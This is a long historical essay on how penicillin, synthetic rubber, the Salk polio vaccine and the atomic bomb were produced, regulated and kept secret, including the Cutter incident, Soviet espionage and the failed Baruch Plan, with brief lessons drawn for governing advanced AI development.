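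Heatley went to work with the Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which had expertise in fermentation. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes the work there. Andrew Moyer fed the mould lactose instead of sucrose, then added corn-steep liquor, a by-product of maize milling that the laboratory had been trying to find a use for. The liquor raised the yield tenfold. Oxford had grown its mould on the surface of a shallow broth. Growing it throughout a deep, stirred tank would be more efficient, but Oxford's strain made only traces of penicillin that way. The Peoria staff therefore tested moulds from around the world and found their best one on a cantaloupe from a local fruit market. Scientists elsewhere improved that strain with X-rays and ultraviolet light.

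Florey, meanwhile, visited drug companies, but executives did not want to build factories for a drug that had not finished its trials. According to the University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution*, they also warned that antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, would prevent efficient production. OSRD's medical committee, under the pharmacologist A. N. Richards, told them that the work was in the national interest and negotiated antitrust waivers so that the companies could exchange information. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, the heads of Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle heard about the corn-steep results. George Merck said that if his laboratory could confirm them, industry could produce the penicillin.

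The firms paid for this early work themselves. Gross and Sampat attribute this to patriotism, reputation and the wish not to fall behind one another. The government's role grew in 1943, when the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials, took charge of output. It considered more than 175 companies, chose 21, and gave them priority for building supplies. Priority mattered because penicillin researchers had at times competed with the Manhattan Project's laboratories for equipment, as MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life* notes. The Board also decided where all the penicillin went.

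Pfizer made the most important industrial advance by producing penicillin in deep tanks. It had long used such tanks to make citric acid, but its managers hesitated to use them for penicillin because that would reduce production of other profitable chemicals. In the autumn of 1943 they took the risk and bought a disused ice factory in Brooklyn, which opened as a penicillin plant the following March. Most other American firms had built plants with shallow pans, but the largest of them switched to deep tanks when they learned how well Pfizer's worked.

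American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1.663 trillion in 1944 and more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. One patient needed about a million units, so output in 1943 was enough to treat some 21,000 people, and by 1945 it was enough for nearly seven million. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949.

By 1944 the United States was making forty times as much penicillin as Britain, where the drug came from. Both countries combined private firms with government money. British manufacturers were short of materials and mostly copied Oxford's bench methods. The Royal Navy grew mould in empty gin bottles, and Glaxo used milk churns. The difference in output probably owes more to deep fermentation tanks, better mould strains and new buildings than to how ownership was split between firms and government, although the American government did a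 lot to spread the tanks and strains.

### What the firms shared and what they kept

The companies' first agreement was cautious. Each would do its own research and keep Richards's committee informed, but the committee could share a company's information only with that company's permission. Some firms also made private arrangements. Merck and Squibb agreed to collaborate in February 1942, and Pfizer joined them in September.

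Albert Elder, who ran the War Production Board's penicillin programme, wanted more than this because he thought one producer might find an improvement that would quickly meet the whole need if every plant applied it. Garrison (2021), in *Ensuring that intellectual property rights aren’t a barrier to scaling-up*, reports that the Board shared the government's own findings and asked the firms to share theirs. Merck, Pfizer and Squibb were reluctant to share everything, but the productive strains and the main techniques still reached all the companies.

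Companies cooperated on penicillin partly because there was little intellectual property to own. Oxford had not patented the drug, and the Department of Agriculture reportedly had to license its process patents free of charge. Companies were more guarded in the search for malaria drugs, where a new compound could be very valuable. OSRD had to let them submit compounds in confidence, and many never signed a formal contract. Bush and Richards wanted wider disclosure, but the malaria programme's leader sided with the firms.

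The government also discouraged the investment it was asking for. While companies were deciding whether to build fermentation plants, OSRD was supporting a second effort to make penicillin by chemical synthesis. The chemists did not succeed in time, but success would have made the plants obsolete, and this possibility allegedly slowed the companies down. The Manhattan Project could back several methods at once without this problem, because the government would bear the loss on those that failed. When private firms pay for the factories, government support for competing methods makes them less willing to invest in any one.

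### Synthetic rubber

The government had to go further with rubber, because the United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry to coordinate. More than 95% of the world's natural rubber came from areas within Japan's reach, according to American Affairs, and a single tank needed a ton of it. The main substitute was Buna-S, made from butadiene and styrene. Several companies each held part of the knowledge needed to make it.

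Standard Oil and the four big tyre makers, Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber, agreed to share patents and technical information and to give the rights to the Rubber Reserve Company, a federal corporation. The Polymer Science Learning Center describes this as the first time so many American companies had agreed to share trade secrets. Eleven university groups joined the research. The government then paid for and owned the factories, while the rival tyre companies designed and ran the rubber plants. Contractors operated these plants, as at Hanford, but here several competitors made the same product by a common recipe.

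The synthetic rubber programme built 51 plants for about a third of the Manhattan Project's cost, and production rose from 230 tons in 1941 to over a million tons in 1945. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, almost 7,000 men worked twelve-hour shifts around the clock at Institute, West Virginia, and the first rubber units there started up seven months after construction began.

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks most writers have admired all this too uncritically. According to Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026), Field argues that the first butadiene plant was not ready until April 1943, and that manufacturers still had to blend natural rubber into almost everything they made. He also points to a dispute over whether to make butadiene from alcohol or from petroleum, which Standard Oil and the other big oil companies favoured.

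The oil companies had a respectable argument on cost. During the war, TIME's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* reported that the petroleum in a pound of Buna-S cost at most a cent, against 14 cents for the equivalent corn. That would have settled the matter in peacetime, but in 1942 speed mattered more than cost, and the companies recommending oil had oil to sell. Officials who depend on an industry for expertise will often have trouble telling its judgement from its interest. In this case they built both kinds of plant. All three big alcohol plants opened in 1943, and the one at Institute made 131,000 tons of butadiene in 1944.

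The government closed the Institute plant after the war and auctioned the main rubber plants to industry in the 1950s. Goodyear bought two of them. Congress, by contrast, turned the wartime bomb project into a state monopoly. Tyres had a large civilian market, and the government did not worry about who else might learn to make them.

### What the wartime contracts left behind

Temporary programmes can have lasting effects. In a later study, *America, Jump-started* (2023), Gross and Sampat used data on all the inventions OSRD funded and found that its spending set off clusters of technology firms around the country. High-tech employment and the number of new companies rose too, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. They attribute this largely to agglomeration, meaning that firms and skilled workers benefit from being near others like them.

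A few administrators at OSRD influenced where American industry would grow for a generation, though they had not set out to. They wanted quick results and gave contracts to whoever already had the people and equipment, so ten universities received more than 60% of OSRD's research money, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone received 23%. Some of the places that received the money would have prospered anyway.

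Penicillin also turned Pfizer from a minor chemical firm into one of the world's leading drug makers. By 1946 the American producers had stopped discussing their methods freely, because they could make money from licences and exports. The Federal Trade Commission later accused Pfizer and several others of trying to monopolise another antibiotic, tetracycline, as TIME's *Government Dissent on Wonder Drugs* reported. The government had arranged the firms' cooperation for the war but had no comparable plan for restoring competition afterwards.

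### The Cutter incident

Ten years after the war, competing drug companies again had to make a new medicine quickly, this time Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Manufacturers grew poliovirus and killed it with formaldehyde, so that it could not cause disease but still prepared the immune system to recognise the live virus. In April 1955, after a successful trial, the government licensed the vaccine within a day. Cutter Laboratories, a small family-owned company in California, was one of several licensed makers.

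Some of Cutter's vaccine contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 400,000 people received the company's vaccine in ten days and that about 120,000 of the doses were contaminated. Most recipients were young schoolchildren, and some passed the virus on to their families. The outbreak severely paralysed 164 people and killed ten. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of public attitudes to vaccination, also gives ten deaths, but reports 200 people permanently disabled and 70,000 mild cases.

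Doctors quickly noticed that paralysis tended to begin in the arm that had received the injection. Idaho, which usually had about 11 polio cases between April and June, had 88 that year, and investigators linked 84 of them to the vaccine. People who had received other companies' vaccine showed no such pattern, which pointed to Cutter. Cutter's vaccine came off the market on 27 April, about two weeks after licensing. Laboratories later found live virus in seven of the eight lots they examined.

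In May the Surgeon General suspended the whole vaccination programme while federal scientists inspected the manufacturers. The new rules required makers to filter out clumps of virus, which formaldehyde penetrated poorly, and to test larger samples. The government also replaced its small vaccine laboratory with a bigger Division of Biologics Standards.

### Why the vaccine went wrong

Formaldehyde destroyed the poliovirus less reliably than Salk expected. He thought it would destroy the same fraction of the surviving virus each hour, so a manufacturer could measure the decline for a few days and project when a tank would be safe. The Swedish virologist Sven Gard and others presented evidence that the procedure did not work as intended, but Salk did not adopt their changes. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's book on the case, lists the makers' incomplete understanding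 of the process as one of several causes. Salk's recipe also used an especially virulent strain, so any virus that survived was more dangerous.

The vaccine had passed the required safety tests, and a little arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose that a tank contains one live particle per litre on average, scattered at random, and that the manufacturer tests half a litre. The chance of finding nothing is

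e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

so about six in ten such tanks would pass. If each dose is one millilitre, roughly one child in a thousand would then receive live virus. The figures are only an illustration, but they show why larger samples mattered. They also show what scaling up does. A fault that harms one person in a thousand could easily go unnoticed in a small trial, and would harm hundreds of people when the same vaccine went to several hundred thousand.

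Haste is another possible cause. Dhawan and colleagues write that officials licensed the vaccine under political pressure. Parents were frightened of polio and wanted the vaccine at once. There was also a good reason to hurry, because every week of further checking would have left some children unprotected. But very little of the skipped checking needed more than a few weeks, and the government did much of it in May anyway, while the programme was halted.

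Commercial rivalry is harder to blame. All the makers were in the same market, yet only Cutter's vaccine caused an outbreak on this scale. Wyeth's vaccine caused 37 cases, which suggests that the problem went beyond one careless firm, but does not show that competition caused it. Manufacturers of a vaccine for horses also struggled to kill a different virus, and their products repeatedly caused outbreaks from the late 1930s to the early 1970s. A government factory using Salk's process that spring would have had the same difficulty killing the poliovirus.

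Rivalry may have done more harm by discouraging companies from being open about their problems. A company struggling to kill the poliovirus in its vaccine has little reason to tell its regulator, and even less to tell its competitors. The War Production Board had pressed penicillin makers to share what worked, but in 1955 the government did not require polio vaccine manufacturers to report failed batches.

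The clearest failure was the regulator's, and competition between firms did not make it necessary. Federal scientists lacked the capacity to check the vaccine properly and relied on the makers' tests. Before licensing, Bernice Eddy, who worked in the government's vaccine laboratory, found that samples from Cutter paralysed monkeys, but her superiors did not pass the warning on to the people advising on the licence. The report on Wyeth's 37 cases was kept confidential, even from public health authorities.

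### Inspection, and the difference between a medicine and a weapon

The penicillin makers had competed too, but outsiders evaluated their product. The firms gave their scarce early supplies to OSRD's medical committee, which arranged for hospitals to receive the drug free in return for detailed reports on each patient. The committee eventually had reports on more than 10,000 people. The comparison with the polio vaccine is only rough, because a poor batch of penicillin was likely to be weak, while a poor batch of Salk's vaccine could start an epidemic.

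A better comparison is with the polio vaccine after May 1955, when competing private companies went on making it under stricter inspection. The inspections largely solved the problem of live poliovirus, but they could still miss contaminants that inspectors weren't testing for. Until 1963, millions of people received polio vaccine containing SV40, a monkey virus from the cells in which manufacturers grew the poliovirus, because the formaldehyde had not reliably killed SV40 either.

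Medicines also have a check that secret weapons lack because the public uses them. Doctors reported what they saw in patients who had received Cutter's vaccine, and investigators could compare those patients with people who had received other manufacturers' vaccines. Families could sue, and Treanor calls the case a landmark for product liability. At Hanford, by contrast, the government had promised to cover DuPont's liabilities. Liability did not stop Cutter from releasing bad vaccine, but it gave every other manufacturer a reason to study what had happened.

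The Soviet Union had a different kind of accident in 1979 at a secret military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk. According to Dhawan and colleagues, somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records. Boris Yeltsin admitted what had happened thirteen years later. The plant had no competitors, customers or outside inspectors, and its workers' earlier complaints about filters and airborne spores had brought no changes.

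Recalling a faulty product works only if the first mistakes are small enough to survive. Ten people died before the authorities had dealt with Cutter's polio vaccine, and a government may be able to tolerate learning from such a failure when the medicine prevents many more deaths. It could not have waited for a failure to learn whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. For a hazard of that kind, inspection has to come before use, whether the government or a company owns the plant.

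The two technologies also call for opposite policies on knowledge. Governments in France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union and China tried to make penicillin during the war and failed, because the published papers did not explain how to produce it on a large scale. In 1947 scientists from Merck spent seven months teaching Japanese manufacturers. By the time they left, ten companies were making the drug, and Japan was self-sufficient within three years. Sharing the method was a great success for a medicine, but with a weapon it would have been proliferation, and every extra firm in the programme would have been another place from which the method could spread.

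## How the bomb spread: rival national programmes, spies and the failed plan for international control

Secrecy could keep the bomb in American hands only if other governments could not work out how to make one themselves. By the end of 1941 the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all had official programmes to study fission, but only the United States produced a bomb during the war. Comparing the five programmes helps to show which parts of the work were hard to discover and which were merely expensive.

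### Five programmes

The table follows Ord's comparison, except for the entry on Japan's separate projects.

| Country | Government commitment | What its physicists got right | What held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Small from 1939, huge from late 1942 | Plutonium, graphite, an efficient reactor layout | Three slow years, and a bomb design that would have fizzled |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | The fast-neutron uranium bomb | A wrong measurement of graphite, and no industry to spare |
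| Germany | Moderate from 1939, never scaled up | Fission itself, and the idea of a plutonium bomb | A wrong measurement of graphite, a poor reactor layout, lost scientists |
| Soviet Union | Begun in 1939, cut back in 1941, about 50 people in 1943 | Fast neutrons, graphite | Invasion, little uranium, a poor reactor layout |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941, about 100 researchers | | Little uranium, and separate army and navy projects |

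Britain's main contribution was to see that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons. Physicists thought of slow neutrons first because nuclei absorb them more readily, but a slow reaction would heat the uranium and push it apart before much of it had split. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who were working in Britain as refugees from the Nazis, estimated that with fast neutrons a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Less than a year earlier, a French physicist had published an estimate of 44 tons. Soviet physicists also worked out that the neutrons had to be fast, but the Germans apparently did not.

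Reactors caused more trouble. They work much better when lumps of uranium are spaced out in a lattice within the graphite or heavy water, as Leo Szilard realised in New York in July 1939. In an even mixture, the more obvious layout, the uranium absorbs too many neutrons before they have slowed down. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures, calculated that these would need enriched uranium, and put reactors aside. In 1943 Soviet spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and the physicists found the lattice almost at once. The Germans mostly experimented with layers. They first tried a lattice in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

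British and German physicists measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out as a reactor moderator. The Americans later told the British about the mistake, but nobody told the Germans, who had to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

These errors were not hard to fix, but the people who had made them never went back to check, and correction usually came from outside. The Americans and British corrected each other, and spies unintentionally did the same for the Soviet physicists. From 1943 only the Germans and Japanese were still working alone, and neither got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The five programmes were therefore not really independent trials, which weakens the comparison. But they do suggest that a programme that hides its results from everyone has nobody to point out its mistakes, a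 drawback that advocates of secrecy seldom consider.

Government control did not always mean a centralised project. In Germany, several groups competed for the same uranium and heavy water. The loss of scientists probably contributed more to the German failure than this competition did. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work others had cited before 1933 emigrated. Germany also had enough money, since it spent more on V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. By April 1942, three months before the Americans, its physicists had shown that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, but they did not use this result to argue for a much bigger programme.

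### Szilard's secrecy campaign

The first attempt to control the knowledge came from a private individual, Szilard. He thought of the neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war, and he feared what Germany might do with the idea. He told few people, applied for a patent, and in 1936 gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Ord finds that the patent made almost no difference.

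When news of fission came out in January 1939, Szilard expected Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to think of a chain reaction too. He meant to ask both to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi and Szilard each thought his own approach was the conservative one: Fermi wanted to play down a possibility that might come to nothing, while Szilard wanted to assume that it would happen and take precautions. They met in March with Edward Teller, who sided with Szilard, and Fermi agreed to go along with the majority.

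Joliot-Curie's team published anyway. Their second paper, on 22 April, reported a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a secret project immediately afterwards.

Ord connects the episode with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can release something, the decision falls to whoever is least worried about it, even when most of the others think it is a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the people involved should pool their estimates or vote. Fermi, Szilard and Teller did this, but they had no way to bind the researchers in Paris to their decision.

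Szilard had more success afterwards. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner, who knew of Szilard's concern about secrecy, sent him a draft on turning uranium-238 into a new explosive element, the idea behind the plutonium bomb. Turner agreed to hold the draft back.

A good deal was still published. Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and an American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. But the Germans seem to have overlooked the Soviet figures, and the Soviets seem to have noticed the neptunium paper only three years later, when spies had told them why it mattered. Szilard's silence about graphite may have kept Germany dependent on heavy water, but the Germans might also have missed Fermi's paper had it been published. According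 to Hatz, Katja Grace, who studied the campaign in detail, credits Szilard with limited or ambiguous success at best. She thinks the campaign made physicists more aware of how others might use their work and probably helped bring about the official censorship that followed.

### Soviet spies

Wellerstein (2013) writes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that the main purpose of much of the project's secrecy was to keep the Germans from finding out about it. German spies seem to have learned little, but the Soviet Union, an ally, learned an enormous amount. The table lists some of the main things it learned, with Ord's attributions, several of which are uncertain.

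| Date | What Soviet intelligence obtained | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | A summary of the MAUD report, Britain's findings on the bomb | John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary |
| March 1943 | News that reactors could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb | Possibly Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme |
| October 1944 | A description of the implosion bomb, which crushes plutonium inwards | Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos |
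| February 1945 | News that the United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium | Probably Donald Maclean, a British diplomat |
| September 1945 | Details of the explosive lenses and the initiator at the bomb's centre | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos |
| October 1945 | Very detailed information on the whole implosion bomb | Fuchs |

Cairncross's summary reached Moscow about when American scientists saw the British findings, perhaps slightly earlier. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, noted that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages.

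Soviet recruiters usually appealed to the good of the world rather than relying on money. Many of their sources were communists who saw themselves as helping an ally against Hitler. The American government was also helping the Soviets, and when they officially requested a kilogram of purified uranium, it sent the uranium but made sure it was impure.

Hiding Los Alamos in the desert did not protect it from spies who worked there. The alliance with Britain had rescued the American programme from its early mistakes, but it also brought in the programme's most damaging spy, Fuchs, who arrived at Los Alamos with the British mission in August 1944.

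Spying is often estimated to have saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. They tested their first bomb in August 1949, so without spies they would probably have done so in 1950 or 1951. Ord concludes from this that even an AI developer with security as good as that at Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to leak within about two months to two years. A developer that planned to build powerful AI first, and to use its lead to make the AI safe just before finishing it, would therefore have very little time for the safety work.

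### Leaks that needed no spies

The secrecy itself revealed some information. Soviet physicists noticed that prominent American scientists had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that they must be working on a bomb. Ord doubts there was any realistic way to avoid this.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government also published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had made the bomb. Groves, who was otherwise obsessed with secrecy, had commissioned it because he knew that scientists would talk once they went home. He wanted to make clear what they could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. The report covered enrichment, reactors and plutonium but left out implosion.

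The first version also mentioned the reactor poisoning that had stopped the first reactor at Hanford. Groves had the sentence removed from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the missing sentence that the problem was important.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) consider the report especially helpful to the Soviet project, and record that the secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. Ord thinks it told the Soviets relatively little they did not already know and mainly confirmed what their spies had reported. Both may be right, because very few people could see the spies' documents, while a government could give a published book to any engineer who needed it.

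The bombing of Hiroshima gave away something more basic, that a bomb was possible at all. Until then, a government considering a large programme risked paying for it and getting nothing. In simplified form, the programme was worth paying for only if

probability of success × value of having the bomb > cost of the programme

and nobody could estimate the probability or the cost with much confidence. In 1941 the British had put the cost of a plant that could make ten uranium bombs a year at $20 million. The American plants cost more than forty times as much. After Hiroshima, governments knew that a large enough effort would succeed. The Soviet Union expanded its programme at once, and Britain restarted its own. No secrecy rule could have protected this piece of information once the United States had used the weapon.

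### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb, which had started the American programme, peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had seen no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. The warning also supported his request for faster work.

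The Germans knew about as much as the Allies in 1942 but made the opposite decision, choosing not to make a bomb a priority. They had concluded that it would take an immense effort, which they could not manage during the war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was not making progress towards one. The British had a spy in Germany, could easily follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. Groves replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely, but could not consider the matter settled while any definite doubt remained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race.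 By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

Germany had no crash programme to build a bomb, so the race was arguably an illusion and the decision to run it a disaster. The United States would have found it much harder to justify spending so much on a bomb in peacetime, so the scientists who pressed for one may have brought nuclear weapons into the world years early. If the first bomb had appeared after Stalin's death in 1953, international control might have had a better chance. Albert Einstein, whose letter to Roosevelt had helped to start the programme, said in 1947 that he would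 have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

Ord still thinks that racing was reasonable. The Germans had discovered fission, committed themselves early and had enough industry. The scientists most feared that Hitler alone would have the bomb, and building one first was a sensible precaution. Ord concedes that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme. He also doubts that better information would simply have calmed everyone down. Some American scientists might have stopped if they had known about the German decision in 1942, but the Germans would very likely have expanded their programme if they had known about the American one.

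Not knowing what a rival is doing can also lead to research on new weapons. In 1943 some of the project's leading scientists feared that Germany might use radioactive material from a reactor to poison food. They had no evidence of this, but they began to study how to do the same and worked out which isotopes would be best. They stopped when further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try it.

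Ord's defence is convincing for the decisions of 1939 to 1942, when nobody could have known that Germany would hold back. It is weaker for 1944, when the project's leaders had good evidence that nobody was racing them, and Groves had set a standard of proof that almost nothing short of occupying Germany could meet. The project's aim had also gradually changed, as Wellerstein describes, from building a deterrent to a German bomb to building a weapon for first use against Japan, which had no bomb.

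### The scientist who left

Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos when the German threat disappeared. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that he heard Groves say at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. At the end of the year, when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was false, but they still insisted he tell nobody why he was leaving.

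Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most had no moral objection and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Rotblat published this account forty years later, and it may be too simple. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists in their programme, and it suited the head of the British mission to remove non-British members. Rotblat's wife was also trapped in Poland. These pressures may have made it easier for him to leave than for his colleagues, but they do not explain why almost nobody else tried.

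Secrecy probably does explain some of it, because it let the project's leaders keep from their staff the fact most likely to make them stop, which was that there was no German bomb. Robert Norris, who wrote a biography of Groves, says in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit how many scientists heard this so that they would go on working.

### Buying up the uranium

The American and British governments also tried to stop the bomb from spreading by controlling the supply of uranium. Their near-monopoly of high-grade ore hurt the Soviet programme, which had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943. Kurchatov said the uranium that Soviet forces found in defeated Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

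Soviet spies reported the monopoly, which gave Moscow evidence that its wartime allies were working against it. The monopoly also made the Americans overconfident. When the government judged how much time it had, it relied on the shortage it had tried to create, which could not last. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use it quickly. In 1948 he told the public that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry to match the Manhattan Project.

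### A plan for international ownership

Some of the people involved had expected the bomb to spread. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, and to begin talks on joint control. Churchill refused. Ord observes that they would have given up little by making the offer, since Soviet spies already had the secrets, though neither leader knew this at the time. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

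The most serious plan for international control came in March 1946 from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientific adviser. The committee thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough, because much of the work needed to make reactor fuel is also needed to make a bomb. It proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own and run every dangerous activity. The authority would mine and refine all the world's uranium, make all fissile material and operate its own reactors. It would also research weapons, so that nobody could overtake it. National governments and companies could run power stations under licence, with fuel from the authority.

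International ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. Any country with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge what it intended to do with the plant. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have an overwhelming lead if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its territory.

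The plan had a technical flaw. It proposed to "denature" the fuel for power stations by adding another isotope that would make it useless in a bomb. The plan acknowledged that someone with enough skill could reverse this, but critics, including Groves, soon argued that it relied on denaturing too heavily, and later experience supported the critics. The plan also left open whether the authority would destroy or keep the existing American bombs.

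President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American proposal to the United Nations. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan and changed it. He returned mining and refining to private industry, under inspection. He demanded that violators be punished swiftly and that no power be able to veto the punishment. He also wanted the plan to start with a survey of Soviet uranium and to let the United States keep its bombs until the end. On 14 June 1946, he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

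Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the plan.

### Why the talks failed

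The negotiators spent much of their time arguing over the veto, but it hardly mattered. If a great power had broken the agreement, the others could have threatened war with or without a vote. The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their technical progress and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to give up both before the Americans gave up anything.

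A fairer sequence would not have solved the problem of inspection. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for its bombers. The Soviets had reason to worry, because several American generals and commentators openly favoured attacking before the Soviet Union got the bomb. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. The United States did not attack, partly because the public was tired of war and partly because its forces had few bombs and little idea where the Soviet plants were.

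Neither government was negotiating wholeheartedly. Stalin had committed to building a bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Secrecy left them badly informed even about their own arsenal. In January 1946, one group of military planners assumed it could use 196 atomic bombs, when the United States had about seven.

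Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan for international control had more problems than were needed to defeat it, so clearer proposals and better-informed officials would probably not have saved it. They think success would have required a much bigger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. They admit that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so this conclusion may be too firm. They are also struck by how far the idea got. For a few months the only country with atomic bombs officially proposed to hand them over, and even hardened sceptics supported the policy, though many did so only while they thought they had nothing to lose by it.

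Another study that Hatz reviews, by Boudreaux and colleagues, puts more weight on inequality. On their reading, the Soviets rejected the plan because it would have preserved American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a national project to get ahead and offer to share control later, because the lead would make rivals see the offer as a trap.

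### How long the monopoly lasted

The United States first tested a bomb in July 1945, the Soviet Union in August 1949, Britain in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964. The first rival caught up in four years, as Bush and Conant had warned, and there were five nuclear powers after almost twenty.

Whether central control slowed or sped up the bomb's spread depends on the alternative. If physicists had kept publishing freely after 1940, the idea of a plutonium bomb would have been in print during the war, and the Germans or the Soviets might have moved faster, so secrecy probably gained some time. But if the United States had not run a crash programme, there would have been no designs for Fuchs to copy and no bombing of Hiroshima to show that such an effort could succeed. Compared with that alternative, the centralised project accelerated proliferation. Private developers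 might not have done better, since Ord suspects that such secrets would be even harder to keep in peacetime or in a commercial setting.

Britain's experience suggests that producing the fissile material was a bigger obstacle than secrecy after the war. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew how the bomb worked without help from spies. Britain still took seven years to test one, three years longer than the Soviet Union, which gave the work a higher priority and spent enormous sums on it. As long as making the material required factories on the scale of Oak Ridge or Hanford, a country that knew how to build a bomb could still need years to produce one.

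## Government weapons plants after 1945: the safety record of state ownership

When the war ended, the Army still owned the bomb factories, and Congress had to decide who would run them. The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers lead the new agency and threatened scientists with long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and General Groves testified for it in October 1945. Leo Szilard and many other veterans of the project campaigned against it, and Senator Brien McMahon proposed a commission of full-time civilians instead. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the senators kept the civilian commission but toughened the secrecy rules and added a committee of officers who could take objections as far as the President. The House passed its version by 265 votes to 79, according to the encyclopedia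 article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. President Truman signed the final bill on 1 August, while diplomats were still arguing about the Baruch Plan.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission a state monopoly over every plant that could make enough enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also owned all such material in the country. The President appointed its five members, and the Senate confirmed them. Companies could still run the plants under contract, as General Electric did at Hanford after DuPont left.

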